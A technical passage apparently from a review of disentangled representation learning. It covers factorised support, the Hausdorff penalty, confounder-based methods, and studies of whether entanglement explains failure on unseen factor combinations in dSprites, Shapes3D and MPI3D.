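The requirement concerns only which combinations are possible, not how often they occur. Independent dimensions always have factorised support, but dependent ones can have it too, as in the grid with 45% red circles, 45% blue squares and 5% each of the other two combinations. Roth and colleagues give the example of cows, which usually stand on grass but could stand on sand.

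The same condition follows from the causal definition of disentanglement, in which factors share a common cause c but do not affect one another. The argument compares setting the first factor with merely observing it:

P(z₂ | do(z₁)) = Σ P(z₂ | c) P(c)

P(z₂ | z₁) = Σ P(z₂ | c) P(c | z₁)

The two sums weight the causes differently, so the probabilities can differ. But if every value of each factor is possible under every value of the common cause, both sums are positive for exactly the same values of z₂. Observing the first factor may change how likely those values are, but it cannot rule any out, so every combination occurs.

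The fruit example satisfies this assumption, since some apples and some pears are red, and some of each are round. Colour and shape are correlated, but 13% of the fruits are green and round. If every apple were red and round and every pear green and elongated, the assumption would fail and green round fruits would never appear.

Factorised support can reveal mixing that correlation alone does not. Suppose foot length and height each range from −1 to 1, and every pair of values is possible, though tall people with small feet are rare. The sum and the difference each range from −2 to 2, but when the sum is 2, both factors must equal 1, so the difference must be 0. The sum-and-difference code therefore fills a diamond and leaves the corners of its surrounding square empty, whereas the disentangled code fills its square.

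This works because the factors have limited ranges, but it doesn't exclude every mixed code. Twisting the inside of the square while holding its edges still would mix the two factors and leave the support unchanged. A proof that factorised support identifies the factors therefore needs further conditions on how one code can turn into another, and in practice the architecture has to make twisted codes unlikely.

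### The Hausdorff penalty

To train a model towards factorised support, Roth and colleagues measure how far the codes in a batch are from filling all their combinations. For two latent dimensions i and j, the calculation has four steps:

1. Encode a batch of b images and keep dimensions i and j, which gives b points.
2. Combine every value of i with every value of j, which gives b² points.
3. For each combination, measure the distance to the nearest of the original points.
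4. Keep the largest of these distances.

The result is the Hausdorff distance between the two sets of points. The general definition also includes the distance from each original point to the nearest combination, but here that distance is zero because every original point is one of the combinations.

Suppose a batch contains a red circle at (−1, −1), a red square at (−1, +1) and a blue square at (+1, +1). Combining these coordinate values also gives (+1, −1), whose nearest point in the batch is 2 away, so the penalty is 2. Adding a blue circle at (+1, −1) reduces the penalty to 0. Adding a thousand more red circles at (−1, −1) would not change this penalty, but it would change a penalty on statistical dependence.

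The full objective is the reconstruction error plus a weight γ times the sum of the distances for different pairs of dimensions. Without the reconstruction error, the encoder could make the penalty zero by giving every image the same code. The method, Hausdorff Factorised Support (HFS), can replace the KL term of a VAE or supplement it.

Looking at pairs of dimensions takes much less calculation than looking at all of them together. With 64 images and ten dimensions, each pair has 4,096 combinations, while all ten together have about 10¹⁸. Fewer combinations also need to appear in the data. If the grid had a third factor, size, four pictures would be enough to include every pair of values: a small red circle, a small blue square, a large red square and a large blue circle. The other four combinations could be missing without any penalty.

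When Roth and colleagues averaged the distances in step 4 instead of taking the largest, the DCI score fell from 76.9 to 61.1 without correlations and from 55.9 to 33.5 with one correlated pair. The average includes many combinations that already have close neighbours, while the maximum always depends on the largest gap.

### Results from more than 20,000 models

The table adds four methods to the earlier β-VAE results on Shapes3D. The figures are again median DCI scores, multiplied by 100.

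| Method | No correlation | One pair | Two pairs | Three pairs | One factor with all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 70.7 | 71.6 | 55.6 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| HFS alone | 78.3 | 77.8 | 56.0 | 47.5 | 46.2 |
| β-VAE with HFS | 91.2 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 47.9 | 63.5 |
| β-TCVAE | 77.1 | 71.1 | 63.8 | 47.3 | 49.9 |
| β-TCVAE with HFS | 85.7 | 75.2 | 68.3 | 51.6 | 61.5 |

Roth and colleagues report a maximum relative gain of 61% over standard methods. Their medians give gains of 67% for β-VAE in the last column and more than 100% on dSprites with one correlated pair, where the score rose from 9.5 to 19.7. The dSprites scores still remain low. On MPI3D, the best settings removed the KL term entirely, and the absolute gains were smaller, such as from 11.6 to 14.3 with three pairs.

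HFS also improved β-VAE by 20.5 points when no factors were correlated, more than with one, two or three correlated pairs. Much of its benefit on Shapes3D therefore does not depend on correlations between factors. A general improvement in disentanglement would raise the scores with or without correlations, and an average over all the factors cannot show whether HFS separated the correlated ones in particular.

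The correlated training sets did not fit the assumption well in practice. With σ = 0.1, the correlation formula makes a pair that differs by half the range about 4 millionths as likely as a pair on the line, and the most extreme pairs about 10²² times less likely. These combinations are possible in theory, but almost no batch would contain one, so the correlated factors had something close to partial support. The penalty may still have helped with the other pairs of factors, which varied freely.

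To see whether the codes were more useful, Roth and colleagues trained gradient-boosted tree classifiers to predict the factors from them. HFS improved the predictions by up to 28% when the correlations changed between training and test, with larger gains for larger changes. It helped most when the classifier had few labelled examples or could use only the single most informative latent dimension. With only that dimension, the relative gains reached nearly 80%. HFS helps less when a classifier has plenty of labels and access to the whole code, because the classifier can often undo the mixing itself.

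Increasing β in an ordinary β-VAE also moved the codes closer to factorised support, because independent dimensions always have factorised support. But disentanglement got worse, because the dimensions of a disentangled code are dependent when the factors are correlated.

### When some combinations never occur

Factorised support allows factor combinations to be rare, but requires every combination to occur. If some never occur in the training data, the true factors themselves lack factorised support, and the penalty favours a code that mixes them.

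In the original grid, the disentangled code puts red circles at (−1, −1) and blue squares at (+1, +1). The combination (−1, +1) is 2 away from both, so this code has a penalty of 2. A code that puts the same pictures at (−1, 0) and (+1, 0) has no penalty. Its first dimension encodes colour and shape together and its second is constant, but a decoder can still reconstruct both training pictures.

The same thing happens if only blue circles are missing. The three remaining kinds of picture need three different points, which can form a complete set of combinations only if one dimension takes three values and the other takes one. The only code without a penalty therefore puts all three on a single line. The penalty pushes training toward that code, but training might not reach it, because the pictures would be closer together and harder to distinguish under noise.

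A continuous example gives the same result without losing a dimension. Suppose foot length and height occur only in a narrow band, where their sum lies between −2 and 2 and their difference between −0.5 and 0.5. The sum-and-difference code fills a rectangle, so it has no penalty. In the disentangled code, each factor ranges from −1.25 to 1.25, but the combination (−1.25, 1.25) is about 1.41 away from the nearest combination that occurs. Rescaling the two dimensions changes the size of this gap but cannot remove it.

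Rare combinations can cause a milder version of the problem, because the penalty is computed on one batch at a time. If 1% of the pictures are red squares, about half of all batches of 64 contain none. In those batches, the penalty has the same effect as if red squares were missing from the data. Larger batches would reduce this problem, but they can't supply combinations that the data do not contain.

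### Splitting the data by a suspected confounder

If the cause of a correlation is known, a model can use it directly. Liu and colleagues ask the user for a set of labels that stand in for the common cause, such as the type of fruit. Their framework, C-Disentanglement, requires the latent dimensions to be independent within each type, but not across the whole data set. In the fruit example, colour and shape are independent among apples, so the disentangled code meets the requirement. Unlike the method of Funke and colleagues, which conditions on the factors, C-Disentanglement conditions on the cause of their correlation and doesn't need a label for each factor.

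The justification is the formula for interventions that gave 0.5 for painted fruit. If the labels include every common cause, averaging over them gives the true effect that changing one factor has on another. Irrelevant labels do no harm unless they are effects of the factors. Suppose that all four combinations in the grid are equally common and someone labels each picture as "blue circle" or "anything else". In the second group, every blue object is a square but only half of the red ones are, so splitting the data has created a dependence between colour and shape.

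In the VAE version, called cdVAE, the encoder produces a separate Gaussian for each group. A classifier estimates which group an image belongs to, and the model uses that estimate to combine the Gaussians before reconstructing the image. The published algorithm compares each Gaussian with one of standard width that has the same centre. Its KL term therefore constrains the widths but not the centres, whereas the KL term in an ordinary VAE also pulls the centres towards zero. Because cdVAE's KL term does not require the centres for different apples to be independent across dimensions, the experiments support the method more than the theory does.

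In one experiment, half of the Shapes3D training images followed a rule that linked an object's colour to its shape, such as making cubes red. The test images did not follow the rule. Liu and colleagues varied how much the model knew about the groups behind the correlation and measured how often it identified the shape:

| Group labels | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.2% |
| Partial (two groups) | 84.5% |
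| Full (four groups) | 88.2% |

In a comparison at the same correlation strength, β-VAE scored 80.7%, the earlier causal method CAUSAL-REP scored 81.9%, and cdVAE with partial labels scored 84.4%. All three scored between 93% and 95% on images that followed the training distribution. Knowing more about the groups thus reduced the drop in score, but even full labels did not eliminate it.

The groups in this experiment came from the rule that created the correlation, so the labels were certain to be relevant. The common causes in CelebA are unknown, so the researchers split the photographs by whether the person wore glasses. cdVAE had the lowest reconstruction error, 0.18 compared with 0.27 for β-VAE, and its codes came closest to factorised support. But wearing glasses is unlikely to be a common cause of most facial attributes, so these results do not show that the method removed confounding.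 The labels must also be discrete, which makes it difficult to use continuous causes such as age or temperature.

### Recombining codes from two images

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, from October 2025, turns factorised support into a test of the decoder's pictures. If every combination of latent values is possible, exchanging some of the values between two images should produce another realistic image. The method trains for this directly:

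1. Encode two images, each as a set of latent vectors.
2. For each position in the set, choose at random which image supplies the vector.
3. Decode the combined code into a new image.
4. Adjust the model so that the new image looks realistic to a separate, pretrained diffusion model, which stays fixed.
5. Encode the new image again, and adjust the model so that the result matches the combined code.

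The last step is necessary because the decoder could otherwise ignore the code and draw any realistic picture. Reducing the distance between the two codes was not enough, since the model could make all its codes nearly identical. The training objective therefore requires the new code to be closer to the combined code than to the codes of other images.

The user must know beforehand what kind of factor to look for, because this determines the rule in step 2. A face has one nose shape and one hair colour, so each must come from exactly one of the two images. Objects in a scene are interchangeable, so the rule can take any selection of them from both images, as long as the total number stays the same. To separate style from objects, the user reserves some vectors for style and applies a different rule to each group. The rest of the method stays the same, whereas earlier methods needed different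 objectives or architectures for attributes and objects.

This objective does not require independence, but it depends on which pictures the diffusion model rates as realistic. In the original grid, swapping the colours of a red circle and a blue square produces a red square and a blue circle. If the diffusion model has learned only from the training pictures, it may rate both as unrealistic and so push the encoder towards a code that never produces them. A diffusion model that can already generalise to red squares would give the right signal, but then the generalisation to unseen combinations would come from the diffusion model, not from the requirement on the code.

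## Does entanglement explain failure on unseen combinations?

The third premise is that a mixed code fails on new combinations because it is mixed. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) gives an argument for it. If a model learns the joint distribution of colour and shape from data without red squares, it gives red squares a probability near zero. If it learns the two distributions separately, it multiplies the probability of red by the probability of square, both of which are above zero. For the original grid, the product is ½ × ½ = ¼.

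However, a model can assign red squares a probability of ¼ and still be unable to draw or recognise one. Drawing and recognising red squares depend on the encoder and decoder, neither of which processed one during training.

Early experiments appeared to support the premise. *Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018) removed some kinds of handwritten digit from the training data, such as thick 7s or narrow 0s, and the retrained model could still reconstruct them. *Spatial Broadcast Decoder* (2019) gives the example of a pink elephant, which is easy to imagine with a code that represents colour and object separately but may be impossible with one that mixes them. Montero and colleagues (2021) objected that the digit experiment did not vary the degree of disentanglement, so an entangled model might have done just as well.

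### Encoder errors and decoder errors

An autoencoder can reconstruct an unseen combination incorrectly for two reasons. In an encoder error, the encoder maps the image to the wrong code. In a decoder error, the code is correct but the decoder produces the wrong image from it. A classifier that predicts the wrong label from a correct code makes a similar mistake, called a readout error.

Suppose that blue circles are missing from the grid, and that the other three pictures have the codes (−1, −1) for a red circle, (−1, +1) for a red square and (+1, +1) for a blue square. A blue circle should then have the code (+1, −1). If the encoder gives it (+1, +1) instead, even a perfect decoder will draw a blue square. If the encoder gives it the correct code and the output is still a blue square, the error is in the decoder.

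Encoder and decoder errors produce the same output, but they give different results in other tests. If the encoder is wrong, it assigns displaced codes to new images, and a better decoder does not help. If the decoder is wrong, new images get the expected codes, but the picture is wrong even when an experimenter supplies the correct code. A model can also make both errors.

Neither error requires a code that mixes factors on the training data. Let s₁ and s₂ range from 0 to 1, and suppose that the training set contains no images in which both exceed ½. One possible encoder is

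z₁ = s₁, z₂ = s₂ − 2 × max(0, s₁ − ½) × max(0, s₂ − ½).

For every training image, at least one of the two maxima is zero, so z₂ = s₂ and the code is perfectly disentangled. For a new image with s₁ = s₂ = 1, z₂ is ½, the same value as for a training image with s₂ = ½. Nothing in the training data favours the encoder that always outputs z₂ = s₂ over this one.

### From one missing combination to a missing block

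In 2021, Montero and colleagues tested models on gaps of increasing size. For dSprites they used three levels:

- Recombination to element: dividing the values of each of the five factors into three groups gives 3⁵ = 243 cells, and one cell is missing. It contains small ellipses in one corner of the image, within one range of rotations.
- Recombination to range: all squares in the right half of the image are missing, whatever their size, rotation or height. This removes about a sixth of the data set.
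- Extrapolation: everything in the right half is missing. The positions themselves are then new, so this does not test unseen combinations.

The researchers trained ordinary VAEs, β-VAEs with β = 8 and β = 12, and FactorVAEs with three penalty strengths. They ran each model three times and reported the run with the most disentangled code.

All the models could reconstruct the missing ellipses, and the entangled ones tended to be more accurate. With β = 12, small ellipses often came out as circles. This level is a weak test because the training set contains very similar images, such as slightly larger ellipses in the same corner.

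No model could reconstruct squares on the right. The results were very similar when the researchers instead removed large squares, or squares rotated by more than 90°. But entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct position, while more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape they had seen there.

To test a perfectly disentangled code, Montero and colleagues removed the encoder and gave the decoder the true factor values. Its average error on the new images was lower, but it still did not draw squares on the right. The decoder must be at fault here rather than entanglement, because each input number represented only one factor.

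### The composition task

Since unsupervised training did not produce fully disentangled codes, Montero and colleagues used a different task in their 2022 study. The model receives two images and a query that names one factor, such as shape. It must draw the first image with the shape from the second:

1. The encoder turns the images into codes z_a and z_b.
2. The model combines them as z = (1 − c) ⊙ z_a + c ⊙ z_b, where c gives each dimension a weight between 0 and 1 and ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry.
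3. The decoder draws the result from z. It must also reconstruct the two original images.

In one version, c is the query itself, so a query for shape replaces exactly one dimension. The image can be correct only if that dimension contains only the shape. In the other version, the model learns to compute c. Typical models had disentanglement scores above 0.95.

The dSprites training set had no squares on the right, the Shapes3D set had no pill shapes in the second half of the hue range, and the MPI3D set had no cylinders in half of the arm's range of movement. The models usually reproduced the position or colour of the new combinations but not the shape. They turned squares into ellipses, pills into spheres and cylinders into pyramids.

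A high disentanglement score did not prevent failure on unseen combinations. On dSprites, the error of a VAE with a score of 1.00 rose from 7.5 on familiar images to 367 on new ones, while the error of a VAE with a score of 0.88 rose from 8.4 to 183. Each result comes from a single model, and the two models also computed c differently, so the comparison does not show that disentanglement made the failure worse.

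The codes showed that the models were making encoder errors too. On dSprites and Shapes3D, the encoder moved new combinations so far towards familiar ones that their codes overlapped. On MPI3D, the shift was smaller, but the new codes were more spread out and drifted further when the arm was further from its familiar positions.

Two more experiments isolated the encoder. In one, the researchers trained it without a decoder to output the true factor values, so its training target was disentangled. Its outputs for new combinations still shifted towards those for familiar ones. In the other, they trained a decoder on all of dSprites, froze it, and trained a new encoder on data without squares on the right. The model still drew most of those squares incorrectly, although the decoder had learned to draw them. An encoder can therefore fail even when its decoder has seen every combination. The 2021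 experiment showed that a decoder can also fail when it is given perfect codes.

Removing squares from half of the image also makes them rarer than other shapes. When Montero and colleagues rebalanced the data so that every shape was equally common, the models separated the factors more consistently but still failed.

### Factors that control the same pixels

In all of these failures, the missing combination involved shape and another factor that affects the same part of the picture. Montero and colleagues call such factors interactive. The colours of the floor and the wall do not interact, because they affect different pixels.

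Adding and subtracting pictures makes the difference clear. Suppose that a training set contains every combination of two floor colours and two wall colours except a blue floor with a green wall. Pixel by pixel, the missing picture is

(blue floor, white wall) + (red floor, green wall) − (red floor, white wall).

The red cancels on the floor and the white cancels on the wall. The same calculation for a square on the right would be

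(square on left) + (circle on right) − (circle on left).

If the circle fits inside the square, adding the separate effects of shape and position leaves the four corners of a square on the left and a circle on the right. Networks can combine factors in other ways, but a network that has learned their separate effects still needs to learn how shape and position jointly determine each pixel.

Montero and colleagues tested this explanation by repeating the experiment with combinations of factors that control different pixels. The table gives results for Wasserstein autoencoders, a variant of the VAE that matches the overall distribution of codes to the prior, rather than each image's distribution. All five used the fixed version of c.

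| Data set | Missing from training | Same pixels? | Disentanglement | Error on familiar images | Error on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | squares on the right | yes | 0.98 | 2.0 | 45.1 |
| Shapes3D | pills in blue or purple | yes | 0.97 | 7.5 | 224.2 |
| Shapes3D | warm floor with cold wall | no | 0.95 | 5.9 | 32.9 |
| MPI3D | cylinders in half of the arm's range | yes | 0.98 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
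| MPI3D | cylinders and spheres with a salmon background | no | 0.97 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

The encoder now put new combinations in the expected places, and the reconstructions looked right. But for floor and wall colours, the error in the table still rose more than fivefold. With the learned version of c, it rose only from 5.1 to 6.4. Errors are not comparable across data sets, partly because a wrong shape changes fewer pixels when the object is small.

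Montero and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to associate images with factor values without learning how the factors produce an image. This deficiency doesn't show when the factors affect separate pixels, because the model can read each factor from its own part of the image. They argue that a model must learn to invert the process that generates the image.

Instead of using an encoder to find an image's code, a program could search for the code whose decoded picture is closest to the image. With the frozen decoder, such a search might have found the right code for a square on the right, even though the encoder did not. *Generation is Required for Data-Efficient Perception* (2025) compares decoder-based and encoder-based perception in theory, using cases such as recognising a dog in a park after seeing dogs only in houses. It argues that learning from little data requires a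 generative model.

### Other decoders and codes

The spatial broadcast decoder gives every pixel location a copy of the code and that location's coordinates. The 2019 paper that introduced it reported better generalisation to new positions, and Montero and colleagues repeated its tests using their composition task. They removed circles from either the centre or one corner of the image. In a harder version, they used two shapes, a triangle and a square, and removed only one of them from those areas. Each table cell gives the error on familiar images, then the error on new ones.

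| Shapes in the data | Centre missing | Corner missing |
|---|---|---|
| Circles only | 116, 158 | 114, 4,313 |
| Triangles and squares | 130, 268 | 129, 524 |

With circles only, the model encoded the missing central positions in the right place. It failed when the missing positions were in a corner, where their codes shifted towards the nearest codes for positions seen in training. Horizontal and vertical position control the same pixels in both tests, so their interaction alone does not determine the result. Positions seen in training surround the missing centre but border the missing corner on only two sides.

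Adding a second shape made the model fail in the centre as well, but the error in the corner grew much less than it did with circles only. This may be because the other shape still appeared in the corner during training, so the decoder had at least learned to draw something there.

Shape also differs from position because it is a category rather than a quantity. Montero and colleagues therefore tested CascadeVAE, which has both discrete and continuous latent variables. It also failed on dSprites, where it replaced some squares with hearts. But its latent code was poorly disentangled and gave each shape several values even on training images, so this result does not rule out that discrete codes could help.

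Another model tested, Commutative LieGroupVAE, represents changes in a factor as mathematical transformations of the code. Its disentanglement score was about 0.9. It reconstructed new pairs of floor and wall colours but failed on blue and purple pills and on squares on the right.

### Seventeen ways to predict the factors

*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) tested 17 approaches on predicting factor values from an image, a task that doesn't require generating an image. Four approaches first learned a code with little or no supervision and then used labels to train a small readout network. The others trained a network directly on the labels, in some cases after pretraining on photographs.

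About 30% of each data set was available for training. The data were split randomly and in three systematic ways. In the composition split, the test set contained new combinations of values seen in training. In the interpolation split, it contained values between those seen in training, and in the extrapolation split, it contained values outside the training range.

The table compares a β-VAE with a convolutional network (CNN) that had the same type of encoder but was trained directly on labels. CelebGlow consists of generated faces that vary in smile, age and hair colour. The score is again R², here multiplied by 100. A model that always predicts a factor's average value scores 0, and a worse model scores below 0.

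| Data set | Model | Random | Composition | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | β-VAE | 78.2 | 0.1 | 64.0 | 18.3 |
| dSprites | CNN | 82.3 | 33.1 | 83.1 | 57.7 |
| Shapes3D | β-VAE | 99.9 | 99.6 | 90.8 | 34.4 |
| Shapes3D | CNN | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 48.9 |
| CelebGlow | β-VAE | 68.4 | 43.7 | 66.2 | 43.5 |
| CelebGlow | CNN | 95.4 | 75.9 | 86.9 | 57.9 |
| MPI3D (photographs) | β-VAE | 79.4 | −6.2 | 10.9 | −9.9 |
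| MPI3D (photographs) | CNN | 99.8 | 34.7 | 26.3 | 18.3 |

On new combinations, 16 of the 17 approaches scored above 93 on Shapes3D, but none scored above 49 on MPI3D. Schott and colleagues suggest that Shapes3D is easier because the floor, the wall and the object are always in roughly the same places, so a network can read each colour from a fixed spot. Their explanation agrees with the results for factors that control separate pixels.

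The composition splits also differed in difficulty. A Shapes3D image was in the training set if at least one of four factors (floor colour, wall colour, object colour and viewing angle) had its first value. Every pair and triple of these factors' values therefore occurred in training, and only combinations of all four could be new. An MPI3D image was in the training set if at least one of the two joint angles was among the first six of its 40 positions, so (34/40)² = 72% of angle pairs never occurred in training. The gap between the two data sets therefore has at least two possible causes.

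None of the composition splits withheld a shape, so they do not repeat the test with squares on the right. They do show that some encoders can handle factors that share pixels. The dSprites scores are low partly because a square looks the same after a quarter turn, so its rotation cannot be identified. When Schott and colleagues limited rotations to less than 90°, the CNN scored 53.3 on new combinations of rotation and position. DenseNet scored 97.6, and CoordConv, which adds pixel coordinates to its input, scored 99.1. The β-VAE scored 4.3.

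To test whether the readout network caused the errors, the researchers gave it the true factor values instead of a learned code. Its R² was above 0.99 on every split, so the encoder was the more likely cause. The decoder that received true factor values still failed, but this is consistent with the readout result because generating an image from the values is much harder than copying them.

These models' errors also resemble those in the composition task. When one factor took values outside its training range, the models still predicted the other factors fairly accurately, but their predictions for the unfamiliar factor moved towards its average in the training data.

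More disentangled codes gave better predictions overall, with a correlation of 0.63 between the DCI score and R², though the relationship varied between data sets and splits. The disentanglement methods were less accurate than models trained directly on labels. In *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023), weak supervision often produced DCI scores above 0.99, but disentanglement did not correlate with a readout network's accuracy on images unlike those the encoder had seen in training.

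### Codes based on transformations

In a thesis chapter based on the 2023 paper *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representations*, Tonnaer studied models that learn how an image changes. In the simplest case, each factor has its own circle in the code, and changing the factor rotates a point around that circle. Turning an arrow by 30° should always rotate the point on the angle circle by the same amount, whatever the arrow's colour. A new combination of angle and colour then results from two rotations the model has already learned.

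The training used information about the transformations that relate the images. Two of the data sets had two factors with 64 values each. Square varied the position of a square that reappeared on the opposite side when it left the image, and Arrow varied an arrow's angle and hue. Tonnaer removed every image in which both factors, on a scale from 0 to 1, were below a threshold r. The missing share was r², so thresholds from 0.125 to 0.875 removed between 1.5% and 77% of the images.

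The encoder preserved the structure of the code well until r reached 0.5, when a quarter of the combinations were missing. At that point, the Arrow model's codes for unseen combinations no longer fully aligned with those for seen ones, but their overall arrangement was still correct. When more combinations were missing, the two sets of codes began to overlap. The decoder's images still had recognisable angles and hues at r = 0.5 but were distorted at higher values. Tonnaer concludes that a model may encode unseen combinations fairly well even if it decodes them poorly.

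This result differs from that of Montero and colleagues, who found encoder errors, but the tasks also differed. Tonnaer measured the structure of the codes only on Square and Arrow, where both factors are continuous and cyclic. On dSprites and Shapes3D, the symmetry-based model made the usual mistakes. It redrew squares on the right as other shapes in the correct position, and it redrew oblong objects in new colours mostly as spheres of the correct colour.

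The symmetry-based model had some advantage over six other VAE-based models in the approximate likelihood of new images on Square, but not on the other data sets. The comparison is also uneven because Tonnaer trained the symmetry-based model with information about the transformations, whereas standard VAEs learn from images alone.

### Is entanglement necessary or sufficient for failure?

Entanglement is not necessary for failure on unseen combinations. The decoder that received the true factor values had a perfectly disentangled input for every combination, including the new ones, and it still could not draw squares on the right.

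For encoders, the answer depends on which images are used to measure entanglement. In the formula from the beginning of this section, z₂ depends only on s₂ for the training images but on both factors for the new ones. The encoder is therefore disentangled if we measure only on training images, yet it still fails, like those in the composition task. If we measure on all possible images, it is entangled, but so by definition is every encoder that confuses new combinations in this way, so calling it entangled does not explain the failure.

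Entanglement is not sufficient for failure, because some entangled models succeed. One entangled model from Träuble and colleagues reconstructed pairs that had almost no chance of appearing in training, and some entangled VAEs reconstructed the missing ellipses.

A code that discards information, such as the single number for "size", is certain to fail on some combinations, but the immediate cause is the missing information. The code that contains only foot length fails for the same reason, although it does not mix any factors.

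Entanglement could make failure more likely even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient, but the evidence is mixed. Schott and colleagues found a positive correlation between disentanglement and accuracy. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) cites two studies of VAEs in which disentanglement had either no relationship or a negative one with generalisation to new combinations. Both studies used codes with one number per factor, and the paper examines whether codes with a vector per factor could combine disentanglement with generalisation.

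Entanglement can also matter more for some uses of a representation than for others. The main problem with Kim and colleagues' robot policies was that they relied on the camera viewpoint, and separating the task from the visual conditions greatly improved them. A decoder that cannot draw a square on the right has a different problem, which separating shape from position does not solve.

### Why the results differ

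The successes and failures differ in the shape of the gap in the training data, the type of factor, and whether the factors control the same pixels.

| Test | Code on familiar images | Gap in the training data | Factors | Same pixels? | Result on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size and orientation | entangled | pairs become rarer away from a line | both ordered | partly | reconstructed |
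| Circles in the centre | fairly disentangled | block with familiar positions all round | both ordered | yes | reconstructed |
| Circles in a corner | fairly disentangled | block at the edge | both ordered | yes | failed |
| Angle and hue of an arrow | symmetry-based | a quarter of all pairs | both cyclic | yes | encoded fairly well, drawn recognisably |
| Squares on the right | highly disentangled | block | one category | yes | failed |
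| Cylinders with a salmon background | highly disentangled | block | one category | no | reconstructed |

Generalising is easier when the training factors are correlated than when a whole block of combinations is missing. In the data of Träuble and colleagues with σ = 0.2, a pair whose values differ by half the range is exp(−0.5² / 0.08) ≈ 4% as likely as a pair on the line. The model could therefore learn from many moderately unusual pairs, and only the most extreme ones were almost absent. When squares are missing from the right half of the image, their probability drops to zero at the middle.

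Ordered factors, such as size, help because a model can continue a pattern. If the code changes steadily as an object grows, the same change may work at an unfamiliar orientation. Ellipses, squares and hearts have no such order. A model that has seen ellipses and hearts on the right has little information about how a square would look there, unless it has learned to move any shape.

The models failed when the factors affected the same pixels and the missing combination was also hard to infer from neighbouring examples, either because it lay at the edge of the familiar range or because one factor was a category. Sharing pixels was not enough to cause failure, since the models could draw circles in the centre. Nor was having a categorical factor, since they could combine cylinders with a new background colour.

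The rows come from studies with different models and data, so this pattern is a possible explanation that still needs testing. The best comparisons change one condition within a single study, such as the location of the gap for circles or the choice of factors in Shapes3D. The 2021 study comes closest to changing only the degree of mixing, because its models had different penalties but the same gaps in their training data. More disentangled codes did not help those models generalise to unseen combinations.

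## How many combinations must be seen

How well a model can infer a missing combination from its neighbours depends partly on how their codes relate to one another. In the simplest case, each factor value contributes a fixed vector, and the code of a combination is the sum of these vectors:

z(colour, shape) = u(colour) + v(shape)

A code with this property is linearly factorised, or additive. In such a code, three cells of the grid determine the fourth:

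z(red square) = z(red circle) + z(blue square) − z(blue circle)

The contributions of "circle" and "blue" cancel, which leaves those of "red" and "square". If the three codes on the right are (−1, −1), (+1, +1) and (+1, −1), the red square's code must be (−1, +1). The same arithmetic works on pixels for the colours of a floor and a wall, but it fails for factors that affect the same pixels, such as an object's shape and position. An encoder could still represent those factors additively in its codes.

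The code for the red square cannot be calculated without the code for the blue circle. Suppose the training set contains only red circles and blue squares. Adding any vector t to the vector for "red" and subtracting it from the vector for "circle" leaves the codes for both training combinations unchanged but shifts the code for the red square by t. The training data are therefore compatible with any code for the red square, even if the code is known to be additive.

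Additive codes can be entangled. In the sum-and-difference code for foot length and height, each dimension adds a contribution from foot length to one from height, so the code is linearly factorised even though both dimensions mix the factors. The single number for "size" is also additive, but it gives people with different builds the same code. Additivity is useful only if changing one factor can't have the same effect on the code as changing the other.

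### Two partners for each value

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, studied grids in which two factors have n values each and every value occurs in k training combinations. They prove that if the code is additive, k = 2 is enough to build a linear classifier that is correct on all the other combinations. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 of the 100 combinations would do. The classifier comes from the following construction:

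1. Average the codes of the training images for each seen combination, and subtract the overall average.
2. Write each result as the sum of an unknown colour vector and an unknown shape vector. This gives 2n equations for 2n unknown vectors.
3. Solve the equations.
4. Split the code of a new image into a colour part and a shape part, and compare each part with the vectors from step 3.

This requires the code to be exactly additive for both seen and unseen combinations. Other factors, such as position, must vary the same way within every combination so that they average out. The colour and shape vectors must also be independent enough for step 4 to separate them, which rules out the single number for "size".

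Even under these assumptions, two partners for each value are not always enough. In the following grid, every colour occurs with two shapes and every shape with two colours.

| | Circle | Square | Star | Heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | seen | seen | unseen | unseen |
| Blue | seen | seen | unseen | unseen |
| Green | unseen | unseen | seen | seen |
| Yellow | unseen | unseen | seen | seen |

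Adding a vector t to "red" and "blue" and subtracting it from "circle" and "square" changes none of the eight seen codes, but it moves the red star by t. The data therefore determine how red differs from blue and how green differs from yellow, but not the offset between the two blocks. This is the original grid with blocks instead of single values. Pooling two robot data sets that share no instructions or viewpoints produces the same pattern. The block grid still meets both conditions that Gaudi and colleagues place on partial support, since every value occurs and every seen combination has a neighbour that differs in exactly one factor.

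Uselis and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments and proof by arranging the seen cells in a loop, so they never form separate blocks. The first colour occurs with the first and second shapes, the second colour with the second and third, and so on, until the last colour occurs with the last shape and the first. In a four-by-four grid, the loop runs from red circle to red square, blue square, blue star, green star, green heart, yellow heart, yellow circle and back to red circle. However, their proposition and published algorithm require only two combinations per value, so both need the further condition that the seen cells are connected.

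The proof also treats the 2n equations as independent, but one of them always follows from the others. In the loop, the equations that pair each colour with the shape of the same number have the same sum as the remaining equations. This error is harmless because the same vector can be added to every colour and subtracted from every shape without changing any combination. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, a 2026 paper by the same three researchers, gives the correct number of independent equations, 2n − 1.

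### Which cells can be filled in

For two factors, it is easy to check whether the seen codes determine all the others. A colour and a shape are linked if they occur together in training. The seen codes determine the rest exactly when these links connect all the colours and shapes, directly or through other values. This takes at least 2n − 1 cells, for example one full row and one full column.

Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, give the rule for any number of factors. They write each combination as a list of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each value it contains. A missing combination can be filled in if its list is a weighted sum of the lists for seen combinations. The weights must add to 1 but may be negative, as in the calculation for the red square. They call the set of such combinations the discrete affine hull, and prove that under their assumptions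 extrapolation beyond it is impossible.

They also calculate how many randomly drawn combinations are enough. For m factors with d values each, 2cd(m + 1 + ln d) draws determine every combination with a probability of at least 1 − 1/c. Five factors with ten values each have 100,000 combinations, and about 1,660 draws are enough with 90% probability. For a ten-by-ten grid, the formula gives more draws than there are combinations, so it is informative only for larger spaces.

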